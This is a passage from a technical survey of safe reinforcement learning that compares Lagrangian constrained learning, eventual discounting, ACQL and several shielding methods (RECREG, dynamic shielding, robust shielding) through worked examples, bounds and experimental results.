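With the limit set to epsilon, the constraint is the same as the bounded-risk condition from the previous section. Goodall and Belardinelli object that constrained decision processes enforce safety only in expectation and do not guarantee that unsafe events never occur. This objection is strong when costs add up over an episode, because many low-cost runs can offset a few disastrous ones in the average. It is weaker here because the expected cost is the probability of a violation, which Goodall and Belardinelli themselves limit to epsilon. The remaining difference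 is that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield keeps the risk below epsilon from the first step of training, whereas a constrained learner can be expected to do so only once it has found a solution.

The usual way to look for a solution is to combine return and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − epsilon), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ acts as the penalty. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, and the program then updates λ according to the measured cost:

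λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − epsilon)),

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent breaks the rule too often and falls when the agent is safer than it has to be.

In the bomb example, suppose that epsilon is 0.01 for one visit, η is 100, λ starts at 20, and the agent finds the best policy for each λ. It first learns to stay, with a risk of 0.0225, so λ rises by 1.25 per round. After three rounds λ is 23.75, which is above the break-even value of about 23, so the agent learns to leave immediately instead. Its risk is now far below the threshold, so λ falls by about 0.94, the agent returns to staying, and it keeps alternating between the two policies. In the long run it stays in three rounds out of seven and its average risk is exactly 0.01, but in each round when it stays, its risk is more than twice the threshold.

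The best policy under the constraint chooses Stay with probability 3/7 on every visit. No fixed penalty leads the agent to that policy, because the agent prefers to leave when the penalty is above the break-even value and to stay when it is below. Practical algorithms change the policy and the penalty multiplier gradually, which reduces the swings between staying and leaving, but the policy can still violate the constraint during learning.

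Quint and colleagues tested what a monitor adds to such an algorithm. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, a robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. Two agents learned with the same Lagrangian method, but only one received the monitor's state. The monitor read the distance to the nearest hazard on a ten-point scale. The table shows four of the twelve environments, with values relative to an agent trained without constraints. Each cell lists the agent with the monitor first.

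| Robot and task | Return | Violations at the end of training | Cost over the whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, pushing, level 1 | 0.549; 0.692 | 0.042; 0.496 | 0.061; 0.543 |
| Point, reaching goals, level 1 | 0.750; 0.918 | 0.427; 0.925 | 0.281; 0.503 |
| Car, pushing, level 2 | 0.256; 0.025 | 0.086; 0.115 | 0.124; 0.202 |
| Car, pressing buttons, level 2 | 0.031; 0.009 | 0.147; 0.009 | 0.076; 0.078 |

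The agent with the monitor had a lower cost over training in eleven environments, fewer violations at the end in nine, and a higher return in seven. The benefit cannot have come from remembering the past, because "never touch a hazard" is an invariant. The monitor probably helped by condensing the sensor readings into one useful number. These tests limited the expected cost to 25, which restricts the agent's average contact with hazards but does not limit the probability of any contact.

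### Why a distant penalty counts for too little

Discounting can make a penalty too weak to prevent a violation. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 10 for missing the 30-step deadline in Seaquest has a discounted value of only 10 × 0.95³⁰ ≈ 2.1 when the submarine picks up a diver. An agent that can gain 3 immediately by ignoring the deadline will do so, even though it is then certain to violate the rule.

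Discounting also distorts comparisons between risks. Suppose one route leads to a violation at the next step with probability 0.1, and another leads to a violation after 50 steps with probability 0.4. With a penalty of 1 per violation and a discount factor of 0.95, the expected discounted penalties are 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and 0.4 × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.031. An agent that minimises this penalty takes the second route, even though it is four times as likely to lead to a violation.

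Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, found the same problem in tasks that an agent has to repeat forever. Their agent receives a reward of 1 whenever an automaton visits an accepting state, and it succeeds if these visits never stop. In their example, action A always succeeds, with a visit at every second step. Action B succeeds only with probability α, but then produces a visit at every step. With α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.95, the expected discounted return is 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3 for A and 0.6 / (1 − 0.95) = 12 for B, so the agent chooses B and fails in 40% of runs.

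Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount factor only to steps that start in an accepting state. All other steps leave the weight of future rewards unchanged. Any successful run is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20, however much time passes between visits. A is worth 20 and B only 12, so the agent correctly chooses A.

Goodall and Belardinelli apply the same idea to violations. The monitor assigns a cost of 1 to each step in the violation state, and discounting applies only there. A run that keeps the rule costs nothing. A run that breaks it costs 1 / (1 − γ) in total, whether the violation happens at step 5 or step 5,000. Therefore

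expected cost = Pr(violation) / (1 − γ),

and a policy that minimises this cost also minimises the probability of a violation. They train their backup policy in this way.

For general tasks, eventual discounting is only an approximation. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's probability of success is at most 2m · log(1/γ) below the best possible, where m is the highest average number of visits to accepting states that any policy makes in its unsuccessful runs. For m = 5 and γ = 0.99, the gap is at most about 0.10. If some policies can repeat a task any number of times before failing, m may be infinite, in which case the bound is useless. For safety rules the error disappears, because a run that never breaks the rule never visits the violation state, so m is 0.

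### Learning the worst moment of a run

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL) replaces the sum of costs with the smallest safety margin in a run. Each step has a margin, which is positive while the agent keeps the rule and negative when it breaks the rule. For a forbidden region, the margin could be the distance to the region's edge. A run with margins of 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5 has the value −0.1, so it counts as unsafe.

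The agent learns two estimates for each action in each product state, one of the return and one of the smallest future margin. It picks the action with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated margin is above 0. ACQL filters actions as a shield does, but it learns the filter from experience, so the filter is unreliable at first.

Discounting affects this estimate as well. For each observed step, the learning target is

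γ_c · min(margin now, estimate at the next step) + (1 − γ_c) · margin now,

where γ_c is a separate discount factor for safety. Suppose the margin is 1 at safe steps and −1 from the violation onwards. If a violation is certain in k steps, the estimate settles at 1 − 2γ_cᵏ. With γ_c = 0.9, this is already positive for k = 7, so the filter lets the agent walk into a violation seven steps away. With γ_c = 0.99, the filter detects certain violations up to 68 steps ahead. ACQL therefore moves γ_c towards 1 during training. For finite environments, the paper proves that the estimates converge to the optimal ones in the limit.

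The constraint requires the expected smallest margin to be above 0, which still does not limit the violation probability. If the smallest margin is 1 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40%, the average is 0.2, and the policy satisfies the constraint. When outcomes are random, a designer who wants to keep the violation probability below a threshold such as 0.01 needs the cost of 1 on first violation instead.

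The experiments compared ACQL with two older methods on three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The Logical Options Framework (LOF) trains a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward at every unsafe step. The other method, a reward machine with counterfactual experience and reward shaping, ends the episode at the first violation. The table gives the percentage of successful test episodes for each robot, in the order above, averaged over five training runs.

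| Task | ACQL | LOF, penalty of 1,000 | Reward machine, episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| two goals in order, no safety rule | 83.8; 100; 98.8 | 98.8; 98.8; 91.2 | 0; 0; 1.2 |
| one goal, one forbidden region | 100; 95.0; 85.0 | 0; 15.0; 8.8 | 3.8; 2.5; 3.8 |
| two goals, region forbidden until the first | 60.0; 97.5; 87.5 | 0; 0; 0 | 2.5; 0; 0 |
| endless loop, one forbidden region | 62.5; 82.5; 77.5 | 0; 0; 0 | 0; 0; 0 |

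The reward machine's results reveal little about safety, because the method also failed at the task without a safety rule. LOF's results are more informative because it reached both goals in over 90% of episodes when nothing was forbidden, but succeeded in at most 15% once there was a region to avoid. A very large penalty was evidently not enough to teach these agents a usable safe route.

The third task's rule depends on history because the region is forbidden only until the robot reaches its first goal. ACQL's average success rate for the point mass is 60%, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points over five training runs, so three runs must have succeeded in every test episode and two must have failed in every one. Reporting only the average can therefore hide a considerable chance that a training run produces a useless policy.

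Part of ACQL's advantage comes from a technique for learning from failed attempts to reach a goal. Without it, the success rate over all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. A second test isolated the safety constraint by replacing the smallest margin with a discounted sum of costs. Success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits. The summed version applied its limit to each action separately, so the result does not show how a learned multiplier would have performed.

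### Breaking the rule to learn its cost

An agent that learns from penalties has to break the rule before it learns the penalty for doing so. Goodall and Belardinelli note that ACQL gives no explicit safety guarantee during learning. The ACQL agent also takes some random actions in training, which bypass the filter it has learned so far.

A strict threshold makes this problem worse. To adjust a multiplier, the program has to measure how often the agent breaks the rule, which is hard when violations are rare. If the threshold is 1% and the true risk is 2.25% per run, about one in ten batches of 100 runs contains no violations. The program would then lower the penalty, although the risk is more than twice the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1%, an agent that just meets the limit breaks the rule once in a thousand runs on average, so a reasonable estimate takes many thousands of runs and a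 fair number of violations.

The standard reply is that violations in a simulator harm nobody. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* trains an agent entirely in simulation to control a robot arm, which has to reach three points in a storage cabinet without hitting the wall or the table. The agent succeeded in all 16 simulated test episodes, and the researchers report that the same policy also worked on the real arm. They had made the simulated cabinet match the real one exactly, and they leave larger differences between simulation and reality to later work.

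Relying on a simulator weakens the claim that penalties need no model, because a simulator is itself a model of the environment. It is a less demanding model than a shield requires, though, because it only has to generate the next state, while a shield's designer has to know every possible next state or its probability. If no adequate simulator exists and a violation would do real damage, a penalty offers no protection until the agent has learned from it.

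## The case for learning the missing model of the environment

A shield can protect an agent before it has learned anything, but someone must first supply a model of the environment. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that worst-case shields are therefore practical only for known environments or simple rules, whereas reinforcement learning normally starts in an unknown environment. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* adds that complete and accurate models are rare, but data are often available because an exploring agent produces them at every step. On this view, designers should keep the shield and learn the model from those data.

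The designer already has the monitor, which comes from the rule, but still needs a model of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. This model only has to cover responses that affect safety. The most important of these are the responses to dangerous actions, which an agent without a simulator can observe only by taking those actions.

### Inferring a finite-state model from past runs

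Waga and colleagues call their method dynamic shielding. While the agent learns, a second program infers a finite-state model from the recorded runs, combines it with the monitor into a safety game, and computes a shield from that game. It regularly replaces the shield as new runs come in. The method assumes that the agent's action and the environment's move together determine what happens next. Chance events, such as the amount of water that flows into the tank at each step, must therefore be visible as moves of the environment.

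The program uses a variant of RPNI, an established algorithm. It first arranges the runs in a tree, where two runs share a branch until their inputs differ. It then merges points of the tree that seem to behave alike, if the merged model still reproduces every recorded output.

Suppose a robot on a narrow path has made two runs:

- forward (clear), forward (cliff)
- forward (clear), back (clear), forward (clear)

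The robot reached a clear cell by stepping forward both at the start and after going forward and back, so the program can merge these two points. The merged model predicts that another step forward at the end of the second run would take the robot over the cliff, so the shield can block that step even though the robot has never tried it in that situation. Without merging, the shield could only block exact repetitions of sequences that had already ended badly.

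Merging can also make the shield too strict. The original algorithm merges two points unless the data contradict the merge. A point that the robot has only just reached has no recorded continuations, so the algorithm can merge it with the edge of the cliff, and the shield may then block a harmless step. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if the same sequence of inputs and outputs, longer than a set minimum, has followed both. The minimum is higher while episodes are short, as they often are early in training.

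The program also needs a rule for actions that the agent has never tried. If the shield blocked all of them, the agent could not explore. Waga and colleagues send every unknown transition to an extra state that counts as safe, so the shield blocks an action only if the learned model contains evidence against it. The shield therefore does not prevent the agent's first encounter with a new kind of danger.

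Waga and colleagues compared dynamic shielding in simulation with an unshielded agent and with safe padding, an earlier method that also learns a model but does not merge states. They ran each of seven tasks 30 times. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour in every task, but the size of the improvement varied. Compared with the unshielded agent, it reduced these episodes by about 77% in a car-racing task, but by only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a five-by-five grid with a second, randomly moving robot.

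The effect on the finished controllers also varied. In a taxi task, the share of test episodes without undesired behaviour rose from 57% to 100%. In the grid with two robots, it fell from 80% to 73%, and the mean reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield overgeneralised from past failures and blocked useful exploration. Building the shields lengthened a training run by as much as two and a half hours.

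### Learning the probabilities as well

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* drops the assumption that the environment is deterministic. Its algorithm, IOALERGIA, also starts with a tree of past runs, but it records how often the agent followed each branch. It merges two points if what followed them does not differ significantly in statistical tests, then turns the counts into probabilities. If the agent chose "right" 200 times at a merged point and slipped down 20 of those times, the model gives that slip a probability of 0.1.

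The researchers tested this on 24 slippery grids, in which the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a pit. The model recorded only the type of terrain and which neighbouring cells were pits, not the agent's coordinates. After every 1,000 training episodes, the program learned a new model from all runs so far and computed a new shield from it. The shield allowed an action if its probability of avoiding pits for the next two steps was at least 95% of the safest available action's probability. The initial shield allowed every action, so the agent had no protection during the first 1,000 episodes.

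During training, the program treated unknown actions as leaving the agent's situation unchanged. For permanent use after training, the researchers propose treating every unknown action as leading to a violation. This gives the trained agent more protection, but during training it would have prevented the exploration that the model depends on.

The grids had three layouts in eight sizes each, and the shield's benefit depended on both layout and size. In the zigzag layout, where the direct route passes close to the pits, the shield made almost no difference in the three smallest grids. In the fourth-smallest grid, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes and unshielded agents after about twice as many. In the two largest grids, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. Results were similar in a layout with walls. In the third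 layout, where the pits lie further from the best routes, agents learned to avoid the pits equally well without a shield.

The shield helped in the walled grids when the learned model had fewer states than the grid. In the smallest grids, the model had slightly more states, so it offered no advantage over learning about each cell separately. The researchers concede that their method cannot enforce absolute safety, because the agent must experience some violations before the model can predict them. Their rule against entering pits is an invariant, so these experiments do not test a monitor that has to remember the past.

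Both methods need a manageable, finite set of observations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (2025), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues use a neural network called a contrastive autoencoder to build a post-shield for continuous environments.

### A backup policy and a threshold for every step

Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG framework limits risk under explicit conditions. It trains two policies at once, a task policy for reward and a backup policy for safety. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. The shield then estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and follows the backup policy from then on. If this probability is below the threshold for the current step, εₜ, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action.

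This test doesn't depend on how risky the task policy is. Goodall and Belardinelli contrast it with Recovery RL, an earlier method that also has two policies but estimates their combined risk. Recovery RL can therefore rate an action as dangerous because of what the task policy might do later, even if the backup policy could still prevent a violation, so it may intervene more than necessary.

The thresholds must add up to at most epsilon because their sum bounds the probability of a violation after the task policy has acted. Before any such violation, there is a last step t at which the task policy acted. Only the backup policy acts after that, so for each t the probability of such a violation is at most εₜ. Goodall and Belardinelli's safety theorem also requires the backup policy's own risk at the start to be below epsilon.

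These conditions seem slightly too weak, because they do not count the backup policy's risk toward the total. Suppose epsilon is 0.1 and every action in the first state breaks the rule with probability 0.09. In the second state, the agent can choose between a safe action and one with a risk of 0.04. Both steps have a threshold of 0.05. The shield rejects the first proposed action, but the backup policy's action is just as risky. The shield then allows the risky action in the second state, because 0.04 is below 0.05. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 ≈ 0.126, which exceeds epsilon. The argument is sound if the backup policy's starting risk and all the thresholds add up to at most epsilon. This correction makes no difference where the backup policy can avoid violations with certainty.

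Dividing epsilon evenly among the steps is simple but strict. With an epsilon of 0.05 and episodes of 100 steps, each threshold is 0.0005. The robot that has just reached bomb b could not choose to stay for a second step, which carries a risk of 0.0225, even though epsilon would cover two such risks in an episode. For tasks that never end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest thresholds that shrink over time, such as εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²). With an epsilon of 0.01, this gives 0.006 for the first step and 0.00006 for the tenth.

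They also describe a less strict method, which subtracts only the immediate risk of each action and carries the remainder forward for the runs that survive. In the earlier three-state example with epsilon = 0.2, this method allows either shortcut but not both, as ProbShield does.

If every surviving state receives the same remainder, however, the total risk can again exceed epsilon. Suppose epsilon is 0.1 and an action leads with equal probability to state A, where even the backup policy has a risk of 0.18, or to state B, where the agent can choose a risk of 0.09 or none. The backup policy takes no risk in B, so the action's risk under that policy is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, and the shield allows it. Both states receive the full 0.1, and an agent that takes the risk in B has a total risk of 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.135. ProbShield avoids this by budgeting separately for each possible next state.

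### Three ways to estimate the risk

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield calculates the risk of a proposed action. In exact mode, the designer knows all transition probabilities, and a program computes the safest backup policy and the risks before training starts. Only the rewards are unknown.

In model-based mode, the program estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If the robot has tried to leave a bomb 400 times and failed 10 times, the estimated probability of failure is 0.025. The shield uses these estimates to calculate the risk of a violation within the next H steps.

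Model-free mode learns the risks directly, without estimating the transition probabilities. The program keeps a separate table of risks for each number of remaining steps. After a move, it adjusts the entry for the chosen action towards 1 if the rule has been broken, and otherwise towards the estimated risk in the next product state with one fewer step remaining. For the bomb counter, with 324 product states and five actions, a horizon of ten steps requires 16,200 entries.

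Both learned modes look only H steps ahead, so Goodall and Belardinelli have to assume that if an action's risk of an eventual violation reaches the threshold, its risk within H steps does too. They give the example of a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and will hit the obstacle within a limited time. If H is too small, the shield fails without warning. For example, if a submarine needs 45 steps to return to the surface but has oxygen for only 40, a shield with H = 30 would predict no violation and let it dive deeper.

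Goodall and Belardinelli suggest basing H on the monitor, for example on the greatest distance from its starting state to the violation state. Designers can also increase H until the agent is as safe as required, but they then have to measure how often the agent breaks the rule.

### How many visits the guarantee needs

The model-based guarantee depends on how accurate the estimated probabilities are. Goodall and Belardinelli measure the error for each pair of state and action by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. If this distance is at most ε′/H for every pair, the errors over H steps add up to at most ε′, the tolerance. The tolerance has to be smaller than the threshold εₜ. According to their theorem, it is enough for the agent to visit each pair at least

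O((H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ))

times, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is a permitted probability of failure. For a horizon of 10, a tolerance of 0.01, 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the expression inside the O is

(10/0.01)² × 100 × ln(400/0.05) ≈ 1,000,000 × 100 × 8.99 ≈ 900 million.

The agent would have to visit each of the 400 pairs about 900 million times, ignoring the constant that the O notation leaves out. That is about 360 billion steps, which would take about 22 years at 525 steps per second, the speed mentioned earlier for a shield that recalculates risks from a learned model.

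A tolerance of 0.01 is also loose. If epsilon is 0.01 and an episode has 100 steps, dividing epsilon evenly among the steps gives thresholds of 0.0001. The tolerance must be smaller still, which raises the number of visits at least ten-thousandfold, to more than nine trillion per pair. The failure probability δ affects the number of visits much less. The theorem adds up 2δ for every step, so δ = 0.05 guarantees nothing for a run of ten steps or more. Keeping the sum for 100 steps at 0.05 requires δ = 0.00025, but the number of visits depends on δ only through a logarithm, so it rises only from about 900 million to 1.4 billion.

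A safe shield may need less data than these numbers suggest, because the theorem gives a number of visits that is sufficient even in the worst case, where every action could lead to any of the 100 states. On a grid, an action leads to at most five cells. If the designer knows which five, a bound of the same kind would have a factor of about 5 instead of 100, which gives 45 million visits. Estimating a single probability takes even less data, since about 94,000 attempts are enough to determine a failure probability of 0.025 to within 0.001 with 95% confidence.

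In simulation, RECREG with learned risks usually met its required safety level. Those runs probably had far fewer visits than the theorem requires, which suggests that the bound is very loose. But a designer who counts on good results after fewer visits is relying on the simulations, not the theorem.

The theorem also requires visits to every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones, and more efficient statistics would not change that. If an action taken in a cell next to a pit moves the agent into the pit nine times out of ten, 900 million visits to that pair would cause about 810 million falls. The shield is meant to prevent such visits, so a more effective shield makes the agent take longer to collect the data.

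This conflict is less severe for some history-dependent rules. The theorem counts visits to pairs of environment state and action, not product state and action, because the monitor's transitions are already known. The robot can learn what Stay does on a bomb while the counter is at 1, when a second step is still allowed. It then knows what Stay does when the counter is at 2, without having broken the rule. This works only if the dangerous action is harmless at some other point in the history, so it does not work for an invariant such as "never enter a pit".

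### Planning for the worst model that fits the data

Another option is a shield that accounts for uncertainty in the probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each transition probability with a range and requires the shield to keep the risk of a violation within epsilon even if an adversary chooses the most harmful probabilities in these ranges. The shield uses the budgets for possible next states described earlier, but calculates the average budget with the adversary's probabilities.

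Suppose the robot has just reached bomb b, and the data show that Stay works with a probability between 0.85 and 0.94 and that an attempt to leave fails with a probability between 0.015 and 0.04. The best estimates are 0.9 and 0.025, so staying for a second step has an estimated risk of 0.0225. In the worst case, the risk is 0.94 × 0.04 ≈ 0.038. If epsilon for the visit is 0.03, a shield based on the best estimates allows the robot to stay, but the robust shield does not. If more data narrow the ranges to 0.89–0.91 and 0.022–0.028, the worst-case risk falls to about 0.025, and the robust shield also allows the robot to stay.

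The ranges come from samples of each state-action pair. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes them with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to estimate an interval for a probability from a count of successes. Each interval contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − τ, which is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. If there are ψ transitions, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

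The effect of the sample size is easiest to calculate for an outcome that never occurred in n samples. Its probability could still be as high as

1 − (τ/2)^(1/n).

The bomb grid has 81 cells, five actions and up to five next cells for each cell and action, so it has at most 2,025 transitions. For an overall confidence of 95%, τ is about 0.000025. If no falls are observed, the probability of a fall could still be as high as 0.68 after 10 samples, 0.011 after 1,000 and 0.0006 after 20,000. With few samples, the worst-case risk may be too high for any shield to meet the threshold.

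Sampling alone cannot prove that an unobserved outcome is impossible, so the designer has to know either which next states are possible or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. With a known minimum, the program adds up the lower ends of the intervals for the outcomes it has observed. If the sum exceeds 1 minus the minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome. On the slippery bomb grid, where the minimum is 0.025, a rough calculation shows that this takes about 30,000 samples for an action with five possible outcomes.

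The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a bomb grid and Pacman. The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each pair from a simulator and compared robust shields with ones that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could build them, but it could not build them from the smallest samples in a slippery version of Pacman. The other shields often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level when samples were small or moderate. As the samples grew, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield that knew the true probabilities.

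The measurements are a weak test, because each configuration used only three random seeds and each evaluation had only 15 episodes. A policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. The main support for the robust shield is therefore its proof, and the experiments mainly show that a usable shield is possible with a moderate amount of data. On a grid of 225 cells with five actions, 20,000 samples per cell-action pair amount to 22.5 million simulated steps. That is far below RECREG's bound, partly because the program calculates its ranges from observed outcomes and does not have to fix the number of samples in advance for every possible environment.

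### When the protection begins

The methods differ most in what they guarantee while the agent is still learning.

| Method | Needed before training | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Waga and colleagues | labels and visible moves of the environment | holds once the learned model covers all behaviour of the real system |
| *Automata Learning meets Shielding* | labels relevant to safety | none |
| RECREG, exact | all transition probabilities | from the first step |
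| RECREG, model-based | a sufficient horizon | with high probability, after enough visits to every pair |
| RECREG, model-free | a sufficient horizon | in the limit, as the estimates converge |
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | samples, and either the possible next states or a minimum probability | from the first step of policy training, if the ranges are correct |

The convergence theorem for RECREG's model-free mode guarantees good estimates only in the limit, and only if the program keeps updating them with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. It does not bound the number of violations that occur before the estimates are good enough. Dynamic shielding has the additional problem that the shield steers the agent away from informative runs. Waga and colleagues argue that this is harmless in the long run if the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows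 and episodes are long enough to reach every state.

The robust shield protects the agent from the start of policy training because the sampling takes place beforehand. If the samples come from a real robot instead of a simulator, the robot falls during sampling just as an unshielded agent would, and the guarantee does not cover those falls.

However, the robust shield's safety proof does not require samples of dangerous actions. If nobody has ever tried an action, the probability of each possible outcome can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The adversary can then choose a violation wherever one is possible, and the shield judges the action by that worst case. Records of careful human operation could therefore be enough, if they cover some way of operating so thoroughly that its worst-case risk stays below epsilon. The shield would largely confine the agent to what the operators had already tried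 until new data from outside that region became available.

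## What blocking and penalising do to exploration and reward

The main objection to blocking is that an agent cannot discover that an action is useful if it is never allowed to try it. Defenders of shields reply that the agent learns nothing it needs from most dangerous actions, and that every crash ends an attempt that might have reached the goal.

If the agent can see the monitor's state, a shield never raises the highest possible return, because every policy the agent can follow under the shield is also available without it. The shield can still help the agent find a good policy sooner, or find one at all in the training time available.

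### Learning in a shielded environment

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield need not upset the learning algorithm, because the shield and the environment together form one larger environment. A pre-shield deletes the blocked actions from the product of environment and shield. A post-shield leaves every action in place but gives a blocked action the effects of its replacement. Let x be a product state and κ(b | x, a) the probability that the shield executes b when the agent proposes a. The transition function then becomes

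P′(x, a, x′) = Σ κ(b | x, a) · P⊗(x, b, x′),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in such processes also converges here. It converges to the best policy under the shield, which may earn less than the best policy without it.

The argument requires the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, and the replacement probabilities κ to stay constant over time.

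If the agent cannot observe the shield's state, its estimate of an action's value can change with its own policy. Under the bomb rule, suppose the robot sees that it is in cell b but not whether its counter is at 1 or 2. The shield executes Stay when the counter is at 1 and replaces it when the counter is at 2. If the robot proposes Stay with probability p each time, the shield executes a share 1 / (1 + p) of these proposals, ignoring slips. Suppose an executed Stay earns 1, the shield's replacement earns 0, and the robot's own best way off the bomb earns 0.7. With p = 0.1, proposing Stay earns 0.91 on average and looks better than leaving. With p = 1, it earns only 0.5 and looks worse. Neither choice is right at both counter values, and a robot that saw the counter would stay at 1 and leave at 2.

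This problem does not arise when the safety rule is an invariant and the current label determines the state of the abstraction. The shield then needs no memory, and the agent can learn from the environment state alone.

The requirement of constant probabilities excludes some attractive replacement rules. If the shield executes whichever safe action the agent currently rates highest, its choices change as the agent learns, and the proof no longer applies, although the agent may still learn well. Shields with a learned model also change during training. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the learned shield in RECREG eventually stops making mistakes, after which the usual argument applies. Their proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every product state infinitely often. But if the shield wrongly blocks an action, the task policy cannot try it, so only random exploration by the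 backup policy can correct the error.

### Credit for a blocked action

When a post-shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm records the reward for the action the environment received. It also needs a value for the action the agent proposed. Suppose the robot in (b, 2) proposes Stay and the shield instead moves it left, an action with an estimated return of 0.3. The table shows three ways to treat the proposed Stay.

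| Treatment of the proposal | Estimate for Stay | Estimate for left |
|---|---|---|
| punish it (here with −1) | −1 | 0.3 |
| give it the replacement's reward | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| assign it zero | 0 | 0.3 |

Alshiekh and colleagues describe the first two. With punishment, the agent learns that Stay is unsafe without committing a violation. If Stay instead earns the replacement's reward, the agent is indifferent between the two actions and may keep proposing Stay forever, which does no harm while the shield is active. They conclude that the shield has to remain after training in both cases, because even punishment does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

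If the agent ranks several actions, each rejected one can receive an update. When three ranked actions are all unsafe, a single step in the environment can produce four updates, one for each rejected action and one for the replacement. These additional updates may account for part of the faster learning that experiments attribute to shields.

Goodall and Belardinelli raise a further problem with learned shields. Early in training, such a shield may let through an unsafe action with a high reward, and the agent may then get stuck proposing it. Recovery RL treats the proposed action as if the environment had executed it, which they say does not solve the problem. They assign zero instead, through what they call a safety-aware Bellman operator. In the notation used earlier, the learning target for action a in product state x is

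- the expected value of r + γ · max Q(x′, a′), if least(x, a) < εₜ;
- 0 otherwise.

Here r is the reward, Q is the estimated return, and the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next product state. While the program is still learning the backup policy, it uses that policy's risk in place of least(x, a).

They prove that these estimates converge to the best return available under the action limits, provided all rewards are zero or more. Zero is then the lowest possible return, so a blocked action can never look better than an allowed one. The two can look equally good, for instance before the agent has found any reward, and the program must then choose the allowed one.

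With negative rewards, zero can be the highest possible return. In one media-streaming task, a device must keep its data buffer from running empty. It can refill the buffer quickly, for a reward of −1 per step, or slowly, for a reward of 0. When the buffer is nearly empty, the shield may block slow refilling, and the update then gives that action a value of 0. Fast refilling has a negative value, so the agent prefers the blocked action. The error also spreads to other states. With a discount factor of 0.95, a state in which the agent had to refill quickly forever would be worth −20, but the update gives it a value of 0 because of the blocked action. The agent therefore learns to seek out situations in which the shield intervenes.

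Adding 1 to every reward would fix this without changing which policies are best, because every episode in the task lasts 40 steps. Where episodes can end early, the same correction can encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot that received 1 for every step before it reached a coloured cell would have an incentive never to reach one.

The convergence result also requires the same actions to be acceptable on every visit to a product state. Using the same threshold at every step ensures this. If the thresholds shrink over time, the shield may allow an action at step 3 and block it at step 30, so the action has no single correct value unless the agent's state includes the step number.

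### The first experiments with shields

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents in five simulated tasks. The agents in the two grid tasks used Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for each action in each state. The agents in the car and Seaquest tasks used neural networks to estimate these returns.

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
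| robot on the 9 × 9 bomb grid | 2 seconds | learned faster, no violations |
| robot and moving opponent, 15 × 9 grid | 0.6 seconds | no violations; one version found the optimal path |
| car driving around a block | 2 seconds | learned faster, never crashed |
| Seaquest | not reported | same score, no violations |
| hot-water tank | under 1 second | reached an optimal policy much sooner |

On the bomb grid, an unshielded agent with the ordinary penalty for unsafe actions and a shielded agent that ranked three actions both reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded agent with a large penalty did not. The larger penalty did not speed up learning either.

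In the grid with the moving opponent, the treatment of blocked actions affected which route the agent learned. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones found the optimal path. Agents that proposed a single action, or were punished, learned worse routes. In the long run, punishing a blocked action should not change the path that Q-learning finds, because the algorithm values each state by its best action. The difference probably arose because training ended too early, though Alshiekh and colleagues do not investigate this.

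The car receives a small reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each counterclockwise step. Its shield only has to keep it away from the walls, so the agent can use its training to learn which direction to drive. Without a shield, the car still crashed at the end of the simulation. In the water tank, the heater's energy use had several local minima. Both Q-learning and SARSA, a related algorithm, found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but they found it faster with one.

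Seaquest is the exception. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without a diver while it had enough oxygen. This removed the violations but did not improve the score or the speed of learning, possibly because avoiding these mistakes was only a small part of what the agent had to learn. It also had to find divers and fight off enemies.

Alshiekh and colleagues present learning curves but do not mention repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Both grid shields used an exact model of the environment, which is a favourable case.

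### Why fewer crashes can speed up learning

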